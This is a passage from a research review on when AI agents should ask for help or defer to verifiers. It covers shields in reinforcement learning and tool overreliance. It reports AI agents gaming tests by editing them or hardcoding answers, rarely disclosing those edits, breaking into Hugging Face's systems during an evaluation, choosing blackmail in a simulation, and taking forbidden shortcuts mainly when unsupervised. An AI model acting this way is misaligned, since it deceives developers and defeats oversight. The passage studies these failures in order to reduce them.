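A developer could also have a rule outside the model decide when to ask. You et al. had eight models answer trivia questions or consult a larger model that was right 64% of the time. They then applied a simple rule that consulted the larger model whenever the answering model's calibrated confidence was below 64% minus the penalty for waiting. With the same answers to choose from, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices.

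A simpler rule, which used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer, did just as well. At a given price, this rule sent either every question to the expert or none. The models' own choices about which questions to send were therefore worse than treating every question the same way.

This favours an outside rule where the questions are similar and errors are equally serious. Such a rule would be little use for the database clean-up, where the table holding the tax records matters far more than the others, because an agent's average accuracy across tables does not show which table that is.

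### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's data from real users of Claude Code showed that a model trained to ask did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But that figure measures only how often the model asks, and the coding results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that a model can ask often and still miss most of what it needs to know.

Claude also sometimes stops for reasons that have little to do with doubt about a decision. Anthropic found that 21% of Claude's stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. Claude probably runs into more of these obstacles on complex tasks, so it could ask more questions on them even if its judgement stayed the same.

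Good questions matter most on complex tasks, because people supervise those less closely. Among agents that Anthropic's customers built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Experienced Claude Code users also let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, although the experienced users interrupt it more often.

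To find out whether Claude asks at the right moments, Anthropic would also need to examine cases where Claude did not ask. Reviewers could sample actions that users later reversed and check whether asking first would have prevented the mistake.

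## Whether a way to ask for help replaces cheating

An agent may also need help because it cannot complete a task honestly. Suppose the agent cleaning up the database must pass an automatic test that fails unless all six unused tables are gone, but its instructions say to keep any table the company needs. It can delete the tax table, edit the test, or tell someone that the test is wrong. People who think deferring adds safety expect the agent to report the problem if it has a way to. The most direct evidence that deferring reduces harm comes from several experiments that compare agents on tasks like this with and without a way to report problems.

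The harm in these experiments is reward hacking, which is still common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks, although it had not endorsed a shortcut in any of the 200 dilemmas it was given beforehand.

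### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two established sets of coding problems so that no correct program could pass them. One version changed a single expected result, so that a function for finding prime numbers might have to report that 7 is not prime. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents were told to leave the tests alone and to stop if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore meant the agent had cheated, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised a test and returned the answer it required.

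Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 349 tasks from real software repositories. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. The researchers then told the agents to submit a phrase flagging a task for human intervention if they found an error in it. Submitting the phrase ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the tasks, was much smaller. On the original, solvable tasks, the option lowered performance relatively little.

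Nobody replied to the flag, so the agents never received a verdict. The experiment shows the value of letting agents stop and ask for help, but it does not test the quality of that help. The comparison also favours the flag somewhat, because without it an agent that tried to stop received a list of failed tests and had to carry on. This pressure probably explains only a little of the improvement, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%, whereas the flag lowered GPT-5's rate by 45 percentage points.

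Instructions alone can be enough on simpler tasks. On short, self-contained problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. On the repository tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than the flag produced.

An agent facing a contradictory test may not realise that its developer would prefer no solution to a fake one. *CheatBench* (2026) raises this concern about obviously impossible tasks, and shows how much a task's description can matter. Cheating fell sharply when one sentence of a chess task was changed to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs. A fairer test of a reporting channel would use problems that have an honest solution.

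### A reporting tool and a written policy

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) used nine programming problems that each have a correct solution but a faulty automatic checker. Some checkers accept only one of several valid answers, and others contain wrong reference answers. An agent can therefore solve the problem, fail the tests, and be tempted to cheat.

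Gomez varied whether agents had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer and whether they had a written policy prohibiting practices such as editing tests and hardcoding answers (writing expected outputs directly into the program). In the report, the agent describes the problem, what it has tried and what the reviewer should examine. Eight models worked under four conditions, with neither the tool nor the policy, with only the tool, with only the policy, and with both. Each model attempted each problem five times, giving 360 runs per condition. In a fifth condition, agents had neither the tool nor the policy, but the prompt contained a short instruction not to hack.

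A run counted as hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed the test files. GPT-4o inspected the final code for hardcoded answers, and a separate program checked whether the test files had changed. Changing a test counted even if the agent also submitted a correct solution. Across the four main conditions, the agent changed test files in 95 runs, and its solution was correct in 70 of them. In those 70 runs, it had in effect worked around a broken test without cheating on the problem. The last column of the table leaves out such runs, using figures from Gomez's audit.

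| Condition | Runs with hacking | Rate | Rate without edits that accompanied a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction only | 61 | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Tool only | 54 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy only | 35 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tool and policy | 19 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Combining the tool with the policy reduced hacking by 78%, but most of that reduction came from the policy. The tool alone did about as well as the short instruction. Adding the tool to the policy prevented 16 more cases of hacking, but 12 of these were edits to tests that accompanied a correct solution, so the extra protection against wrong answers was small. Such edits can still matter, because a developer who trusts the altered tests may later miss a real fault, and the agents mentioned the change in only 3 of the 95 runs.

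Even the tool's separate effect is uncertain, because its instructions also told agents that reporting a problem is always preferable to gaming the tests. The combined condition's prompt told agents they must escalate if the task conflicted with the policy, while the policy-only prompt told them not to complete the task. Some of the improvement may come from this wording. Gomez suggests testing a tool with a neutral description.

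The small number of problems also limits the evidence. With neither the tool nor the policy, agents hacked in 2.5% of runs on one problem and 77.5% on another. Runs on the same problem tend to turn out alike, so Gomez estimates that the 360 runs in each condition carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. In the most cautious of three analyses, the odds of hacking were 5.6 times as high with neither the tool nor the policy as with both (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6). This is good evidence of a reduction on problems like these, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Gomez also tested only models that hacked in at least 8% of runs during screening, which excluded six others, including Claude Opus 4.8.

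Reporting had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved. They solved 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which filed the most reports, still submitted a correct solution in 10 of the 24 runs where it filed a report with both measures in place.

Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault in the checker. Gomez compared the reports with monitoring, in which another model reads the agent's visible reasoning and code comments. When agents had the tool, monitoring alone identified the fault in 38% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. A developer can use this information to repair the checker, which, unlike a rule against cheating, removes the reason to cheat for every later agent.

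An escalation channel had a much larger effect in Gomez's earlier study of a simulated scenario where agents could resort to blackmail, reducing the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%. One possible reason is that blackmail is plainly wrong, while an agent that edits a faulty test may think it is repairing the test and see nothing to report.

### Having a channel and using it

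The tool alone did not help every model. The table gives the number of runs out of 45 in which each model hacked or filed a report.

| Model | Hacked, neither | Hacked, tool only | Hacked, both | Reported, tool only | Reported, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 11 | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
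| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the tool alone, hacking rose from 24.4% to 28.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 15.6% to 17.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These increases are two runs and one run, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the tool helped either model. These two models and Kimi K2.7 Code used the tool least. The five models that filed at least five reports all hacked less.

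Only 2 of the 154 runs with a report also involved hacking. This does not prove that reporting stopped the agents from hacking, since agents may report faults in the runs where they would have behaved well anyway. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, and it also shows that agents can hack less without reporting anything. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked least in the combined condition, where it filed no reports.

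Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that a rule can be too weak if agents have no clear way to follow it. The agents had to set up software that required a package they could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server and they had no password. They could pass the tests only by faking the package or altering the tests. In a setup system called SetupX, the agents cheated in all 16 runs without a rule, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt prohibited substitutes and told them to report the problem.

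Matter then built a simpler agent and gave it both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report. Neither of the two models Matter tested cheated in any of 16 runs, though the simpler agent may account for part of that improvement. When Matter applied the same remedy to SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, both also needed a dedicated escalation tool. In Repo2Run, the remedy worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Adding a reporting channel may therefore help little if the agent's other instructions all push it to pass the tests.

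The wording of the instructions also affects whether a model escalates or just stops. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave three models seven of the contradictory repository tasks and always let them escalate to a human, ask for clarification, refuse or stop. When strict instructions marked the tests as off limits, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all six runs. With the same tools and the original ImpossibleBench wording, it escalated in none of seven. It did not change the tests under either wording. Zhang did not run the tasks without those four options, so the experiment cannot show whether they prevented any cheating.

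Zhang also sent the agents a false message saying that someone had authorised them to edit the tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol had an open set of tools that made editing easy, it edited the tests in two of seven runs and escalated in none. The agent could have used the escalation channel for its intended purpose by asking a person whether the permission was real.

### Letting agents quit

An agent can also avoid harm by abandoning a task. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with harmless but vague requests. Plaut, who proved the theorems on asking a mentor, is a co-author. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The transfer can't be reversed, so the user could lose all their Bitcoin if the agent guesses wrong.

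The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that told agents they could quit at any time and one that required them to quit in certain situations, such as when they could not rule out bad consequences from any available action. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the results for the prompt that required quitting with those for the ordinary prompt.

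| Model | Quit rate | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.21 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average of 12 models | 25% | +0.39 | −0.03 |

Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by about 0.17 on average, less than half as much as the specific instructions did. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that had been told it could quit noticed the two addresses but still sent the money to the first one. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a "compulsion to act".

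The loss of helpfulness is very small partly because of the scoring. An agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. None of the 12 models reached an average of 2 for helpfulness under any prompt, so an agent that quit every such task immediately would have beaten them all on both scores. Quitting may well be the right response to these requests, but the scores do not measure how much useful work gets done. The scenarios are also deliberately risky and vague, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 72% quit rate does not indicate how often it would quit ordinary tasks. The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain*, where an agent must act in one case and stop in the other, would test that better.

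### Options added without training

These experiments change an agent's prompt or tools at run time and leave the model itself as it was. They show that a channel helps while it exists, but not what training on one leaves behind. When GPT-5 has the flag, its cheating rate on the repository tasks is 9%, which corresponds to h1. Without the flag it is 54%, which corresponds to h0, and it would be 54% again if a developer removed the flag. If the software offered the flag in 90% of runs, GPT-5 would cheat in

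0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 54% = 13.5%

of them. The option creates a gap of 45 points between the two rates without making the model any worse on its own. Training with such a channel might teach a model to report a broken task by whatever means it has, or only to call a particular tool.

Without training, models rarely report problems in another way. Agents in Gomez's experiment could always have described the fault in their final answer. They expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of the 1,800 runs, but in their final answer in only 12%. Most of the final answers that raised concerns came from the conditions with the tool, whose automatic reply included an invitation to mention the issue.

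### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names hard tasks "without a safe exit" as one of the main causes. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach.

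The surrounding software made a large difference here too. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders, which score a model's work during training, to assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. However, a model might exploit these rewards by calling a hard task broken.

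OpenAI has not published measurements of this training's effects. If a model learned only to ask for clarification, it might go back to looking for workarounds when it had nobody to ask.

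## What happens when the verifier is absent

The cleanest tests of whether an agent comes to depend on its verifier use much simpler agents than language models. Researchers train an agent by reinforcement learning to play a game or cross a grid while a shield blocks its unsafe moves, then remove the shield and count the accidents.

### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combined shields with learning agents. The developer specifies what must never happen and supplies a rough model of how the environment can change. A program then works out which actions could lead to an accident that no later action could prevent.

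"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a controller for a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. The tank could gain 6 litres before the controller can close the valve, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the shield replaces choices, the developer has to decide what the agent learns from a replaced action. If the agent receives the reward earned by the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. A penalty gives it a reason, but it may still propose unsafe actions when training ends. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after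 training in both cases.

A shield is a verifier that the agent cannot avoid. It is also unusually reliable, because its mistakes come only from errors in its model of the environment. So if an agent behaves badly after the shield is removed, wrong verdicts during training are an unlikely cause.

### Removing the shield after training

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a shield calculated how likely each corridor was to end in a collision and blocked the risky ones.

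One agent trained without a shield and three trained with one. Two of these three also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, the same penalty as for losing a game. The strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the lenient shield blocked moves with more than a 50% risk. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without a shield.

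| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 925 | 741 | 184 |

The four agents performed about equally well with the shield on, but the agent trained without it did best when it was removed. A developer who tested only with the shield on might have picked the agent with 925 wins, which, without the shield, won 129 fewer games than the agent trained without it. On these figures, the developer's pick would win more games overall only if the shield worked in more than about 91% of them. Its advantage would be at most 12 wins in 1,000, which may be due to chance.

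Critics of deference need this comparison, and it supports their view that training with a verifier can raise h0, the harm rate when the verifier is absent. Wins are only a rough measure of harm, but Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions, and the agent learned to avoid them better when it trained without a shield.

The main reason is that a shielded snake never crashes. An unshielded snake loses 100 points when it hits its opponent, so it learns to avoid moves that lead to a collision. If the shield blocks a move without a penalty, nothing lowers the agent's estimate of that move, and the agent can rate it as highly as a safe one.

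The penalties helped, but the strict version recovered only 78 of the 172 wins lost by training with a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this might be because the shield penalises a move that could cause a crash some steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to work out what the danger is. The fixed size of the penalty may also matter, because it teaches the agent which moves the shield blocks but not how dangerous each one is. If the agent loses 100 points for a crash, it loses only 2 points on average by entering a corridor with a 2% risk of collision, but the strict shield deducts 100 points for that move, the same as for a certain crash.

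The snake agent learned by an off-policy method. Orseau and Armstrong found that this kind of method can learn the best behaviour despite interruptions, but only if they are not too frequent. If a shield blocks a move every time, the agent never finds out what would have happened.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In the same study, a more cautious snake that got no reward for cutting off its opponent had far fewer collisions when a strict shield penalised blocked moves. Another training run might also have produced a better or worse agent. To reduce this uncertainty, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, with ten random starting points for each set-up. They varied the type of safety filter, the learning method and the penalties, and tested every agent with and without the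 filter. They conclude that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

### Fading the shield out

A developer can also remove the shield while the agent is still learning. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six small grid worlds where agents had to avoid hazards such as traps and moving robots without seeing everything around them. After 1,000 practice runs, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of runs with a safety violation, out of 5,000.

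| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues explain that an agent that suddenly loses its shield retains some good decisions but has relied too much on the shield to prevent bad ones. Gradually removing the shield prevented nearly all of the violations that occurred when it was removed suddenly.

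Unlike in the snake game, even agents whose shield was switched off abruptly ended up safer than those that never had one. One reason is that they kept learning after the switch-off, whereas the snakes did not. Another is that unshielded agents in these grids rarely survived long enough to learn the task. In one grid, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. Training with a shield can therefore lower h0 if the agent would otherwise learn very little.

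The earlier example of a coding agent that skips a 5-unit check, because the verifier catches 95% of harmful deletions, also shows why fading can work. If 5% of unchecked deletions would cost 1,000 units and the verifier is on with probability p, skipping the check reduces the agent's reward by

0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.95p) = 50 × (1 − 0.95p)

on average. Skipping becomes the worse choice once p falls below about 95%. In this example, a developer would need to switch the verifier off for only a little more than 5% of deletions to make the agent learn to check.

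Fading the verifier out works only if the training reward penalises harm the agent causes while the verifier is off. Carr and colleagues' agents lost points when they hit a trap without the shield. But if an agent deletes a tax table in June with the verifier off, and the company doesn't notice until January, the agent still earns full reward. Fading the verifier out would then teach the agent to delete data carelessly.

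Fading also causes some accidents, which matter little in a simulation but could be serious in a live database. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield when it is too strict and the accidents it prevents are not critical.

### Later work on robots

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained robots with a filter and then ran them without it. The filter uses a quantity that is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to an obstacle. It limits how fast this quantity can shrink, in proportion to its current value. With a factor of 2 per second, for instance, a robot a metre from a wall could approach it at up to 2 metres a second, but one 10 centimetres away at only 20 centimetres a second. If the robot proposes to move faster, the filter substitutes the nearest safe speed.

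During training, the robot also loses reward for a dangerous proposal, even when the filter corrects it. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. The snakes also lost points for bad proposals, but distance and speed may be easier to learn from than an opponent's future movements.

Other researchers intend the filter to stay in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can ignore safety completely during training and lose no performance in the long run, because the filter keeps it out of danger. By design, safety then depends entirely on the verifier. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each agent with the same filter in training and in use, and describes this as critical to its method. The agent learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that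 the filter rarely has to override.

Keeping the filter can be the right choice, because an agent without one may never learn to be safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an unshielded agent in a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava. The agent learned to do the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

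### How far the comparison carries

A shield intervenes whether or not the agent sees any danger, so the snake never had to recognise a dangerous corridor. A deferring model has to notice that something might be wrong before it asks, which should make it less dependent than a shielded agent. For example, a coding agent that has learned to recognise a doubtful table can still leave it alone when the administrator is away.

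A verifier that acts only when asked does not catch mistakes the model is confident about, so the model can do more harm than a shielded agent while the verifier is working. The model can learn from those mistakes if the training reward counts them.

Asking can also make an agent dependent in a way that shield experiments do not measure. If asking the administrator takes less effort than searching the code for programs that read a table, training may favour asking even when the agent could find the answer itself. The agent would then get less practice at searching, and might be worse at it when nobody could answer.

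The snake got no warning that its shield was gone, but a model that sends its verifier a question and gets no reply can tell that the verifier is absent. The model can then take more care or do things the verifier would have blocked, and training could encourage either response.

A deferring model can also learn from the answers it gets, which should reduce its dependence on the verifier. Frye and Feige (2019) tested this in *Parenting* with an agent that asks a simulated parent to choose between two possible moves, then trains directly on the parent's choices.

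The agent asks less as its surroundings become familiar. After f questions in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f, where p is a setting the developer chooses. After ten questions, it still asks about 90% of the time if p is 0.99, but about 0.1% of the time if p is 0.5. In a grid with deadly water, the agent with the cautious setting averaged 0.6 deaths and 49 questions before it learned the best route. The less cautious setting led to 15 deaths, and ordinary reinforcement learning led to about 2,300.

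After training on similar grids, the agent also needed to ask fewer questions to behave safely in new ones. This supports the case for deferring as a stage of learning and is consistent with Plaut and colleagues' theorem on becoming self-sufficient. But the simulated parent never made a mistake, and the grids were very simple.

### The Absent Supervisor

Frye and Feige also tested how their agent behaved without a supervisor, using the Absent Supervisor environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to reach a goal on a small grid, and the shortest route crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in some runs and absent in others, and the agent can see which. Stepping on the tile loses points only when the supervisor is present, but the environment's designers want the agent to take the longer route every time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compares the problem to diesel cars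 that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

Frye and Feige trained their agent with 50 questions while the supervisor was present, then removed the supervisor. The agent did not plan to use the forbidden tile in any of 100 trials. It still took the best route in 96 of them, and in the other four it ran into a wall because its surroundings had changed. Its good behaviour therefore continued without the supervisor, but the agent had never been rewarded for using the shortcut while unsupervised.

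Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the same environment for language models, which read the grid as text and choose one move at a time. They first tested four models with no training on the task, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

This result shows that the models lacked the safe behaviour, not that they had learned to depend on supervision, since they behaved no better when supervised. It also isn't evidence of disobedience, because the models had no way to know that the tile was forbidden. The prompt showed them only the grid, their own symbol and the available moves, to avoid giving away the safe behaviour.

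### What reinforcement learning changed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the environment's rewards. They also kept a hidden score that always deducted points for the forbidden tile. Before training, all four models did too badly on both scores to show the gap that later appeared between the two, so reinforcement learning produced that gap.

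*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the usual version of the environment, in which the supervisor is present half the time and the tile carries a 30-point penalty. Taking the shortcut earns 47 points unsupervised and 17 supervised. Çağatan and Zhao put the best achievable score at about 40, roughly what the longer route earns. These figures give the following average scores for three ways of behaving.

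| Behaviour | Training reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long route | about 40 | about 40 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | about 43.5 | about 28.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter model reached a training reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A model that always took the shortcut across the tile could not average more than 32 in training, so this one must have avoided the tile in many supervised runs. If it crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised run, that would produce the 15-point gap between the two scores. The largest model therefore seems to have learned to behave well mainly when supervised.

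Çağatan and Zhao do not draw this inference, which is based on average scores. They also had to stop training the 14-billion-parameter model early. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 in training and 10 on the hidden score. Those figures provide no evidence that the model treated supervised runs differently.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration. The models can already find the goal, so they settle on the shortcut before discovering the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and a training method that judged individual steps made no difference. But the table suggests that better exploration would not have been enough. Taking the shortcut only when unsupervised earns more training reward than always taking the long route, so a model that explored every option would still learn to do this.

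Frye and Feige's agent avoided this because it received no training signal while the supervisor was away. Carr and colleagues' agents avoided it because they still lost points for accidents after the shield was gone. These results suggest two ways to keep a coding agent's training from rewarding unsupervised harm. The developer can exclude unsupervised runs whose damage nobody measures, or measure the damage another way, such as by restoring a copy of the database and running the January tax program on it.

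The supervisor in this environment only punishes, and the models cannot ask it anything, so the experiment tests how language models respond to being watched, which is only part of deferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju came closer to testing deference by removing the accuracy signal from their trained model. They measured how well the model decided when to escalate, but not how much harm it did when it had nobody to ask.

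A direct test of safety could repeat the snake experiment with two copies of a coding agent, only one of them trained with an administrator it could ask. Researchers would need to stop all learning before the test and train each version several times, since a single run can mislead. They should also test with and without a notice that the administrator is away, because an agent that is careful only after seeing the notice could still do harm when a question goes unanswered for another reason.

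## What happens when the verifier is wrong

A wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict. The harm depends on how readily models accept wrong verdicts and how often real verifiers give them.

### Wrong results from tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them wrong results from three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents) and a program that runs code. The researchers started from a correct result and changed only the part that mattered. A search for the current German chancellor might return Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer might describe the design as using convolution instead of attention. The result of a calculation might be up to twice the correct value.

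Yang and colleagues first recorded which tasks each model got right without the tool. The override rate is the share of those tasks on which the model then gave the tool's wrong answer.

| Tool | Right without the tool | Wrong result adopted, all tasks | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

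For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. More capable models were also affected, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 having override rates of 33% to 40% on a smaller set of search questions. A model's override rate can also differ widely between tools. Muse Glimmer-30B's was 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with web search.

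A high override rate does not always mean poor judgement, because the models did not know that the results were wrong. Suppose a code executor is normally right 99% of the time, a model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When only one is right, it is the executor about 95% of the time. A model that always trusted the executor would follow a good policy, but its override rate in this experiment would be 100%.

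That defence does not apply to results that are obviously wrong. Models still adopted 12.6% of unrelated answers from search results, such as "11" for the German chancellor, and 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of more than two.

It also doesn't explain why the models so rarely warned the user. When they adopted a wrong result in the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning. But when two Qwen models reported a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. A user who read only the final answer would usually have seen no sign of doubt.

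### When a wrong tool is worse than none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of wrong information and no information on agents answering questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. The search tool returned the right pages, irrelevant pages or nothing useful, and everything else stayed the same. The scores below measure how closely the agent's answer matched the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

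| Model | Right pages | No evidence | Irrelevant pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did much worse with a misleading tool than with no evidence. If the tool is either right or misleading throughout a task, these scores imply that it helps Qwen only if it is right in more than about 44% of tasks. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 79%, because GPT-4o does better than Qwen without help. A tool that helps a weaker model can therefore harm a stronger one.

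A single wrong result did much less damage. Qwen scored 39.1 when only the first search misled it and later ones worked. An agent that can check several times may recover from one wrong result, but an agent that asks an administrator once and then deletes a table has no later result to correct it.

### Teaching models to resist wrong results

Yang and colleagues prompted six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. This reduced the share of wrong calculations the models adopted from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, without lowering accuracy when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for search, reducing adoption of wrong results to 67.6%, but it also made them reject some correct ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, warning agents that tools might be unreliable raised scores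 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

Labelling search results with a reliability score had little effect on how often models adopted wrong ones. The six models adopted 71.5% of wrong results labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. Similarly, You et al. found that stating an expert's accuracy barely changed how often models consulted the expert.

Models can recover from a wrong tool result much more reliably when they are required to check their work than when checking is optional. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 maths problems and corrupted one tool result in each. Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%. When the program required the models to review their work before finishing, both returned to 100%. When the models could choose whether to use a separate checking tool,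 accuracy was between 79% and 85%.

The optional checkers were good, but the models seldom used them. They called one kind in 7 of 54 runs and the other in 19 of 55, and reached the right answer in 25 of those 26 runs. The results for required review are probably too optimistic. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and each error occurred only once, so a model could get the right result by repeating the call. Models did this in 11 of the 55 runs with required review.

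Detecting a wrong result helps only if the agent has a better option than using it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they differed too much. With 70% of results corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Llama scores only 2.9 without evidence, so it has little chance of answering correctly when the filter discards the results. An agent deciding whether to delete a table has a better option, because it can leave the table alone if it distrusts the administrator's approval.

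Yang and colleagues also tried to train models to resist wrong search results. They used examples of resisting, pairs of responses with the resisting one marked as better, or reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers whether or not the search result was correct. The table shows how often each model adopted wrong results after this training.

| Model | Before training | Examples | Preferred responses | Reinforcement learning |
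|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

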